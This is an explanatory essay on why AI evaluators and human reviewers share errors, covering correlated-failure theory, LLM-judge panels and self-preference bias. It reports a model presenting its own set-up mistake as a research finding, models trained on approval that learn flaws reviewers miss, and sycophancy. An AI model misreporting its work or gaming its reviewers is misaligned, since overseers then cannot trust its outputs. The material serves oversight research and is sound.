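The theory imagines a whole population of programs that competent teams might have written. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of that population that fails on it, which serves as a measure of the input's difficulty. Two programs drawn at random from the population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². So far they are independent. But nobody knows beforehand which input will come up, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs. By the definition of variance, that average is:

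P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Two separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts whenever some inputs are harder than others, even if neither team influenced the other. The excess equals the variance in failure probability across inputs, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than the 25% that independence predicts.

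The effect is larger when a few items are much harder than the rest. Suppose 180 of the 200 flawed arguments have plain flaws that each evaluator misses 5% of the time, and the other 20 have flaws that each evaluator misses 55% of the time. The average miss rate is still 10%, but two evaluators working separately will both approve about 6.5 flawed arguments instead of 2.

A panel that decides by majority does even worse when it is very large. A panel of five approves about 12 of the flawed arguments, compared with 20 for one evaluator. Larger panels approve more, and a very large one approves almost all of the 20 arguments with subtle flaws, because most evaluators miss each of those flaws. Its miss rate ends up at 10%, the same as a single evaluator's. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their hypothetical cases, where reliability peaked at seven programs and fell as more were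 added.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) also gives the formula in conditional form. Once one program has failed, the chance that the other fails too is the average of θ, plus the variance of θ divided by that average. The same reasoning applies to a system and its evaluator if they find the same tasks hard. The system's flawed arguments come disproportionately from hard tasks, so an evaluator that errs on 10% of all tasks will probably err on more than 10% of those where the system's argument is flawed.

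#### Twenty-seven programs and a missile

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), directly tested the engineers' hope that separately written programs would fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared their outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

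Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such cases if the programs had failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. Every common fault that the preliminary analysis found involved programs from both universities, so using separate universities did not help.

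One shared mistake concerned whether three points lie on a line. A programmer can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had debugged. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory holds. They also suggested that compilers and tests tend to catch the mistakes peculiar to one programmer, leaving mostly shared ones. If so, careful checking can make a set of programs more reliable but less independent.

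They stressed that they had studied only one small problem. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment on the same problem with AI systems as the programmers. Forty-eight of their 69 programs passed the initial test. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with a predicted 115. Many had used the circle that passes through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes different.

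Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Voting helped far less with the shared mistake. No trio failed on more than 419 cases, but at least one in twenty failed on exactly that many, about as many as a single program at the same point when programs are ranked by failures.

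#### Diversity by design

Two evaluators drawn from the same population can at best do as well as two that fail independently. Popov and Littlewood describe a later extension of the theory, in which developers deliberately use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The variance term then becomes the covariance of the two functions, which can be negative. If what is hard for method A is easy for method B, the pair does better than two evaluators that fail independently.

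Suppose half of the 200 flaws are algebraic and half are statistical. One reviewer misses 18% of the algebraic flaws and 2% of the statistical ones, and the other does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but together they are likely to let through less than one flawed argument rather than two.

It is hard to find methods that really differ. Ron and colleagues varied the model, the coding tool and the programming language. Among pairs of failing programs from different coding tools, more than half still failed on exactly the same cases. Popov and Littlewood also warn that some kinds of testing make programs more reliable only by making them more alike. Their example is back-to-back testing, where developers compare the programs' outputs and investigate disagreements. This misses any fault that leads the programs to give the same wrong output.

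### What agreement cannot reveal

The researchers in both experiments could count joint failures because they had a reference program. Knight and Leveson note that researchers in two earlier studies had treated an output as correct whenever two programs agreed, so they could have missed an error common to both. People who use panels of LLM judges often have the same problem, because they have many verdicts but no answer key to check them against.

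In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate evaluators' error rates without the answer key. Their model treats the correct label of each item as unknown and gives each evaluator its own error rates. The fitting procedure starts with a guess at the labels, estimates each evaluator's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Evaluators who often agree with the consensus get more weight. This works well if the evaluators are conditionally independent, because unrelated errors rarely coincide and disagreements can be used to identify which evaluators make errors.

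When evaluators share errors, the procedure can recover their common opinion instead of the truth. Suppose several evaluators have absorbed a common opinion that is wrong on 20% of items, and each reports it with an independent 10% chance of a slip. Any two of them agree 82% of the time, the same rate as independent evaluators who are each 90% accurate. The procedure would therefore estimate each evaluator's accuracy at 90%, when it is actually 74%.

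When every member of a panel misses the same flaw, using their verdicts more cleverly would not help, because Mahran's point about a single evaluator's perception applies to the whole panel.

Partial dependence, however, leaves traces in the votes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) replaces the assumption that votes are conditionally independent with the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. Each judge has its own tendency to vote yes, and each pair of judges has a coupling, a number that raises or lowers the chance that both vote yes.

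In their three-judge example, judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike and judge 2 tends to differ from both. On one item, judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes. A calculation that knows each judge's error rates exactly but assumes independence gives a 96.8% probability that the right answer is yes. With the couplings included, Balasubramanian and colleagues get 3.8%. Judge 3 has broken with its usual partner to side with judge 2, and that is rare whatever the truth, but 25 times rarer if the answer is yes. (The numbers are contrived, and judges 1 and 3 do worse than chance on their own. The example shows how far the independence assumption can lead astray, not how far it usually does.)

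The theorems cover less peculiar judges, each of whom does better than chance. In the model, the judges form a strong consensus when the right answer is yes, but on a fixed share of those items they agree on no. A rule that assumes independence gets those items wrong even with an unlimited number of judges. The best possible rule gets nearly everything right by answering yes whenever the consensus is this strong, even when the judges agree on no, because a consensus this strong occurs only when the right answer is yes.

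So dependence between judges can carry information if we know how it varies with the truth. Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated the dependence among ten LLM judges on three tasks without an answer key, and beat a weighted majority vote by six to ten percentage points. This gain is substantial, but it depends on the model's assumptions about how judges can be related, and the method would not correct an error common to all ten. They recommend checking the results against a small set of labelled items. For very reliable systems, even that may not be enough. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at very high levels of reliability.

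### When the same evaluator is the better second witness

All this suggests that a second opinion should come from as different a source as possible. But in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found that less varied evidence sometimes confirms a hypothesis more strongly when people are unsure whether their sources are reliable.

Suppose an evaluator has a 20% chance of being competent, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it guesses, approving one argument in five at random, whether or not the argument is sound. Two approvals of the same argument could come from two separate evaluators or from one evaluator asked twice.

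- With two evaluators, the probability of two approvals is 0.36² if the argument is sound and 0.16² if it is flawed, a likelihood ratio of about 5.1.
- With one evaluator asked twice, the probabilities are 0.232 and 0.032, a ratio of about 7.3.

If an argument has an 80% chance of being sound, approvals from two different evaluators raise that to 95.3%, while two approvals from the same evaluator raise it to 96.7%. A guesser would approve the same argument twice only 4% of the time, so the repeated approval is good evidence that the evaluator is competent, which makes both approvals more credible. In this simple model, two approvals from one evaluator are stronger evidence than one from each of two evaluators whenever a randomly chosen evaluator has a better than even chance of being a guesser that would reject the argument.

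The exception depends on incompetent evaluators guessing anew each time. If an incompetent evaluator has fixed prejudices and always repeats its verdict, the second approval adds no evidence, and the chance that the reasoning is sound stays at the 90% it reached after the first.

### Is model-on-model judging circular whatever the model's quality?

The argument in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* can now be set against these numbers. Its central theorem concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model calls on tools, some of which are language models themselves. The theorem makes three assumptions:

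1. The software treats the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as the same kind of thing.
2. It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation.
3. Statements written by a language model can affect how much credence the software gives to other statements.

One model's claim can therefore be treated as established fact because another model agreed with it. Using a better second model changes none of the three assumptions, so the paper concludes that the second model's quality does not matter.

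This is a fair criticism of software. A program that records every approval as an observation effectively treats the miss rate as zero. With the 70% evaluator, it would record 900 arguments as established, 140 of them flawed.

The stronger conclusion, that the judgement is worthless as justification, follows from the paper's definition, under which a step adds justification only if it brings in new observations or rules whose correctness someone has established externally. A language model's approval does neither, so by this definition it adds nothing, even if the model misses only 1% of flawed arguments. Yet approval from such a model would raise the chance that an argument is sound from 80% to 99.7%, so the definition is a poor guide to whether anyone should rely on the argument. The evaluator's quality also matters, since approval would raise that chance to only 84.4% with a 70% miss rate,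 but to 97.4% with a 10% miss rate.

A better argument is that an evaluator cannot supply the likelihood ratio for its own approvals. If it shares the system's errors, it will underestimate how many it misses, for the same reason that it misses them. Someone has to measure its miss rate on arguments whose soundness they know by other means, and the result is a new observation even by the paper's definition. After that, a new approval from the same model is meaningful evidence that a similar argument is sound, however much the model has in common with the system.

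The paper's remedy is to label each tool according to whether it observes the world, computes from observations or generates statements, and to mark everything in the last group as weakly justified. This is safe, and it is a sensible default until someone measures the miss rate. After that, the label leaves out most of what the measurement showed, because an evaluator that misses 20 of the 200 flawed arguments gets the same mark as one that misses 190.

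## How often do AI evaluators share the errors they are meant to catch?

The miss rates for the reviewers of the 1,000 arguments were made up. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often real models make the same mistakes and how much LLM judges favour answers that resemble their own.

Kim and colleagues, who tested models as answer keys, also compared hundreds of models in pairs. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford University's HELM leaderboard. For each pair, they counted how often the two models picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

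When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks.

Models can easily share wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because question writers try to include tempting wrong options. Kim and colleagues accept that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that better models may prefer those. Two strangers would probably share many of their mistakes on such a test too. Still, a judge that chooses the same wrong option as the system will approve the system's answer, whatever made that option tempting.

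The 60% leaves out the questions that the judge gets right, so it is not a miss rate. Suppose all 200 flawed arguments in the example end in wrong answers, and a judge checks each one by solving the problem itself. If the judge gets half of the problems wrong, and its answer matches the system's wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it approves 60 of the 200 arguments, a miss rate of 30%.

More accurate models agree more often when they are both wrong. Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both miss. The prediction rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, while having the same developer adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face questions, the same gain in accuracy added only 5 points, while a shared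 developer added 7 and a shared base architecture added 8. One pair on HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

### Judges favour models like themselves

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure of similarity that covers all questions but doesn't count two models as alike merely because both are usually right. Their measure is called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

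CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. A model assigns a probability to each answer option, and c_obs is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked according to its probabilities, averaged over the questions. The other term, c_exp, is the agreement to expect from two independent models with the same accuracies. If the models give the correct option average probabilities a₁ and a₂, and every question has m options, then:

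c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

A CAPA of 0 means two models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. On questions with four options, two models that are right half the time would agree on a third of the questions by chance. If they agree on 60%, their CAPA is 0.4. Two models that are right 90% of the time would have to agree on about 89% of the questions to have the same CAPA.

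Goel and colleagues then had nine LLM judges mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free form. The researchers calculated accuracy and CAPA from the multiple-choice answers. The judges saw only the free-form answers and had to decide, without an answer key, whether each was right.

One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, a model from a different developer. Yet the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

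Across all the pairs, a judge's marks rose with its similarity to the model it was marking, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is expected, since accurate models deserve better marks and also resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained, and they tended to be lower for the larger judges. The control is imperfect because a model may do better in its own words than its multiple-choice score suggests. Goel and colleagues also point out that their result is a correlation, and that proving similarity raises marks would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

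Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This fits Knight and Leveson's suggestion that the mistakes left after testing are mostly shared ones.

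### A panel of nine

Kohli measured how much a whole panel loses through shared errors. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four tasks were natural language inference. In two of these, the judge reads a short premise and decides how a second sentence relates to it. Given "Two children are asleep in a car", the sentence "Two children are resting" follows, and "Two children are driving" contradicts it. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three tasks, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. The fourth task, RewardBench, asks which of two responses is better. Kohli used 1,000 items for each task.

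Kohli estimated how often each model confuses one label with another, separately for items of low, medium and high difficulty, then used those rates to simulate how independent judges would have performed. The simulation drew each judge's vote at random, regardless of the other judges' votes, and took the majority.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Expected from independent judges |
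|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (inference) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (preference) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first dataset, the nine judges provided as much information as 2.18 independent judges would, so outvoting individual judges corrected very little. On the other three tasks, the best single judge beat the panel, but identifying that judge required an answer key.

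Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than split ones, but much less reliable than they would have been if the judges had erred independently. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. The judges were wrong on about one unanimous item in 11, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about one in 5,000.

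Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it, and attributes 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94% to differences in difficulty, or 13.5% with a finer scale of ten levels. This does not necessarily contradict Eckhardt and Lee, who explained joint failures by difficulty alone, because an item can be easy for people and hard for language models. The equivalent of Eckhardt and Lee's measure would be the share of models that fail on an item, which could account for far more of the gap.

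More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Dawid and Skene's procedure, which estimates each judge's error rates without an answer key, scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly worse than a simple majority. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, which does require an answer key, scored 72.2%. Among the methods that worked consistently, none closed more than 11% of the gap on any task. Weights that took the correlations into account closed 21% of it on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

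Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote from such a panel. That is too strong as a general claim, because Balasubramanian and colleagues beat weighted voting on other tasks by modelling the dependence between judges. Kohli did not test such a model.

None of the four tasks involves checking a long chain of reasoning. An error in one of thirty steps might be easier or harder for a judge to catch than a misreading of a single sentence. On disputed inference items, the majority label may be just the more popular of two defensible readings, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers. But that cannot explain most of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people had agreed.

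### Self-preference

An LLM judge shows self-preference if it rates its own output, or output like its own, higher than it deserves. This is hard to detect because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may be right.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured how much models favour their own answers by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 clinical questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. The answers were shown in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them. A model's bias towards its own answer is the average rank the other seven models gave that answer, minus the rank the model itself gave it. If the others rank an answer fifth on average and its own model ranks it second, the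 bias is three places.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. The other judges ranked its answers between fourth and fifth on average, but Sol ranked them between first and second. The weakest model, Qwen 3.8 27B, seldom ranked its own answers above a competitor's, yet it ranked them 0.32 places higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of 0.97, which was close to the largest possible because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average.

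When Ansari and colleagues told the judges who had written each answer, the bias fell by only 0.09 places. Removing the scoring guide also made little difference. The judges were probably responding to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it offered. In simulated consultations with patients, where judges ranked whole conversations, the bias was about half as large.

But keeping the answer fixed doesn't show which judge is right. A model answers a medical question according to what it has learned about medicine. If it judges by the same standard, it will tend to rate its own answer the most accurate. Where that standard is correct, the other seven judges are mistaken. Ansari and colleagues have asked doctors to review the answers, but reported their results before the review was complete.

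#### Separating bias from quality

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier work that used questions with checkable answers to separate harmful self-preference from cases in which the judge's own model family had produced the better answer.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much of what looks like self-preference in AI judges is uncertainty. A judge that cannot tell which of two answers is right will make many mistakes, and some will happen to favour its own answer. The paper therefore sets a baseline using stand-in models of matched ability and counts only self-preference above that baseline. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, this removed almost all of the average effect. Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference figure fell from 54% to 20%, and five of the eleven models no longer favoured themselves. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of the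 eleven still showed a clear preference for their own answers.

An AI judge may approve a wrong answer because it gets the problem wrong itself or because it is biased towards the system's style. Both errors are equally bad for someone relying on a certificate, but they need different remedies. Using a judge from another model family may remove the bias, but that judge may well get the same problems wrong.

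Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Tech Times also mentions preference leakage, in which a judge favours a model trained on text written by the judge or a closely related model. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so a system can inherit a judge's habits even if the two come from different companies.

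#### How large is the bias?

Some measured biases are reassuringly small. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, compared judges whose training had given them different characters. A judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Biases of this size could decide a close contest between two systems, but they would rarely cause a judge to approve a plainly bad argument it would otherwise have rejected.

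A judge with little bias can still miss a flaw it is prone to itself. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit for other models too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If GPT-6 Astra graded its own report, it would need to notice a flaw in the set-up that it had already mistaken for a result.

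### Mistakes a model can see in someone else's work

Models sometimes leave an error in their own work that they would correct in another's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) showed this by putting the same mistake, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the beginning of the model's own answer, which the model then continued. The wording was otherwise identical. A model that corrects the mistake only when it is in the user's message therefore has the knowledge to correct it in its own answer.

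Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own answer) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A model counts as having corrected a mistake if it reaches the right final answer. Its blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate falls when the mistake is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the user's mistakes but 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 openly available models, all of which answer without first producing a long reasoning trace.

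The blind spot seems to come largely from training. Developers train such models on polished answers, and most of the examples Tsui examined contained no word such as "wait" or "however" to introduce a correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%, and training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models, which learn from text with many self-corrections, either had a small blind spot or corrected their own mistakes more often than the user's.

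Some errors that a system and its evaluator both miss are therefore failures of attention, and easy to fix. But most of the mistakes in this experiment came from outside the model. GPT-4.1 wrote some, and others came from other models' solutions. A model has more trouble finding its own mistakes, because whatever caused them may also keep it from noticing them.

Tsui also tested this with mistakes that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The experiment can't show how many of the rest the models lacked the knowledge to catch. If the same rates applied to the 200 flawed arguments, showing them to the system again as someone else's work would expose between 9 and 22 of them.

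### What a new prompt, context or model family buys

Kohli repeated the MNLI test with a different prompt, with the labels in reverse order and with more randomness in the judges' answers. These changes made little difference, and the panel remained worth between 2.15 and 2.18 independent votes. Requiring the judges to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike, which reduced the panel's worth to 1.94 votes. The panel's accuracy also fell, from 72.0% to 69.2%.

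This fits Tsui's result for "Wait" if prompts help only when the model already has the knowledge to find the mistake. "Wait" prompts the model to make a check it could already make, but rewording an inference question doesn't change how a judge understands the sentence it has misread.

Changing the order of the judge's work can make a large difference, as it did when Zhou's judge had to commit to its own answer first. But it cannot remove mistakes the judge would have made alone, and there would be more of those on problems harder than Zhou's grade-school mathematics.

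Mixing model families seems to reduce shared errors less than the usual advice suggests. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between errors was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest, at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel. On RewardBench, the gap between same-family and different-family pairs was larger, at 0.11.

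Kim and colleagues' regression for the Hugging Face questions allows a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose a judge of average accuracy goes wrong on 100 of the 200 problems behind the flawed arguments. If it shares neither developer nor architecture with the system, it would give the same wrong answer on about 40 of them. If it shares both, it would do so on about 54. Choosing the unrelated judge would lower the miss rate from 27% to 20%, which is worth having but far from independence. (The unrelated judge might also go wrong on fewer of the 200, which would help further.)

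Using a judge from a different model family does much more to reduce favouritism than to catch errors that most models make. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, though this includes each judge's preference for its own answer. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, found a preference in nine of twelve pairings between different models built on Qwen. Evaluators who want to compare systems fairly therefore have good reason to avoid judges from the same families as those systems, and developers have good reason to avoid auditing a new model with an older one from its family.

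It would be better to choose judges by how little their errors overlap than by who built the judges. Error correlations between judges in Kohli's panel ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the formula for effective votes, two judges with the lowest correlation are worth 1.7 votes, and two with the highest are worth 1.25. Goel and colleagues found that differences in errors also help in training. When they trained stronger models on weaker models' labels, the stronger model gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes.

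Measuring shared errors requires known answers, and many evaluators do not even report how well their judges agree. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban picked the papers to illustrate various kinds of failure, so the share in the whole field may differ. Even good agreement would not rule out shared errors. Caban checked the classification of the papers with three LLM raters from different model families. They agreed closely, which shows that the classification is consistent, but Caban and the LLMs may have made some of the same mistakes.

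Adding people to the panel might make its errors more varied. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the inference tasks are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But the comparison favours people because their own majority defined the right answers, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct.

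## Are human evaluators independent of the system?

Human reviewers may not fully solve the problem of overlap among LLM judges. They belong to no model family, but models learn largely from human writing, and developers train models on human approval. A reviewer may therefore share a system's mistakes, or may have helped select for them by approving similar answers during training. Reading the system's arguments can also change the reviewer's mind.

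### Where human and model errors coincide

The argument that whales are mammals because they breathe air is invalid, but many people would accept it because they know that whales are mammals. Psychologists call this tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable belief bias. It can also make a valid argument look invalid, as in "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; therefore penguins can fly," where the conclusion is false but follows from the premises.

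*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people with several language models on three kinds of problem. On simple inferences from one sentence to another, both did well whatever the subject. On syllogisms, which are short arguments like the one about penguins, both were moderately accurate and did much better when the content supported the logic. The hardest problem was the Wason selection task, in which the solver chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule. The models were generally more accurate than people, but the content affected them even more.

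Those models are now old, but *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists later studies with similar results. In one, models tended to choose plausible conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. Another found the same bias across several other rules of logic.

Belief bias is a problem for an evaluator because systems often argue for conclusions that reviewers already accept. But these studies compare average tendencies. Two groups can be equally prone to belief bias and still fail on different arguments, and the number of flaws that both miss depends on how often they fail on the same arguments.

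Kohli reports that all nine LLM judges on the panel disagreed with the human majority on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. About half of their wrong labels on these items were "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of the items overall. Most people saw no contradiction in those cases, so a typical human reviewer would have caught a mistake that the whole panel missed. Items that divided people also tended to divide the models, but the correlation was only 0.30.

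People also seem to share fewer mistakes with one another than the models do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. By the formula for effective votes, this implies an average correlation between people's errors of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 among the models. Kohli drew the human labels at random from a large pool, which is like recruiting strangers. Reviewers who learned their trade from the same textbooks would probably share more mistakes.

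### What training on approval leaves behind

Training on reviewers' approval can improve a system's arguments or only make their flaws harder to see. In the batch of 1,000 arguments, 200 are flawed, and a reviewer who misses 10% of flaws approves 20 of these and rejects the other 180. Suppose training then changes 90 of the rejected arguments so that this reviewer approves them. It could do this by correcting the flaws or by replacing them with flaws the reviewer always misses.

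| | Flawed arguments | Flawed and approved | Miss rate | Chance that an approved argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 20 | 10% | 97.4% |
| 90 become sound | 110 | 20 | 18% | 97.7% |
| 90 get flaws the reviewer misses | 200 | 110 | 55% | 87.4% |

The reviewer's overall approval rate rises from 78% to about 87% in both cases, so it is almost impossible to tell from the reward which one has happened. The miss rate also rises in both cases, because a growing share of the remaining flaws are ones this reviewer doesn't notice. That does no harm in the first case, since the system makes fewer mistakes, but in the second the certificate becomes much less reliable.

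In a 2024 experiment, Wen and colleagues tested which of these happens with real people. In the question-answering part, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. When the reward imitated people's ratings of similar arguments, the share of wrong answers that they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a reward based on general user preferences, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on these results when they found that the reward model had never received the passages.

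The programming part, which needed no passages, shows more clearly how errors can move to places where reviewers don't look. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues saw that people often checked a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so they rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. This crude signal matched people's ratings almost as well as those ratings matched each other.

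Ten students with experience of the programming language then had ten minutes to judge each program. They approved 47.9% of the trained model's incorrect programs, compared with 29.6% of the original model's. The original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, while the trained model's could pass all of a student's tests and still fail most of the full set. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, which led students to rely more on tests, and they contained fewer of the common mistakes that students looked for first. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort does not explain the higher approval rate.

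Passing two simple tests is a much narrower target than pleasing a person, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The direction of the effect is stronger evidence, because when Wen and colleagues trained a model on correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering answers are common across leading models and increase users' trust and preference. Training on users' preferences would therefore tend to reward flattery, as it seems to have done in the GPT-4o update. It is unclear from the summary whether people who receive flattering answers also overlook more mistakes.

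### Checking an answer that is already on the screen

Many reviewers start from a system's suggestion and correct it where necessary. This saves time but exposes them to anchoring (leaning too heavily on the first answer they see) and automation bias (relying too much on automated advice).

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure "according to the AI", and participants judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact written the suggested figures by hand, copying kinds of error that language models had made on similar tables.

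People corrected 82% of spelling-type errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell. They corrected only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company, which were at the bottom of every screen. There were only ten tables, so each percentage is based on very few cases, but the gap is large. A reviewer who misses 69% of conceptual errors is about as useful as the 70% evaluator in the earlier table, whose approval barely raised the chance that an argument was sound. Voting wouldn't help with these errors, because most reviewers miss them.

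Everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion, so it can't show how many of these errors people would have made unaided. Some people saw three wrong suggestions first and others saw three correct ones, but this made no clear difference to how they treated the rest, which is evidence against strong anchoring on first impressions. People with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions, but this is a correlation and may reflect other traits that go with that view.

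Beck and colleagues also warn against measuring quality by agreement between reviewers who have all seen the same suggestion. They cite earlier work in which assisted labelling produced more systematic errors than unaided labelling, where errors were more random. Random errors tend to cancel out across a panel. If reviewers agree because each accepted the same suggestion, their agreement partly repeats the system's answer.

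### A bias that passes from people to a model and back

Influence can outlast the case in which it occurred. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder. The experiment then had three stages:

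1. Fifty people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a small bias.
2. An image-classifying program trained on their answers said "more sad" 65% of the time.
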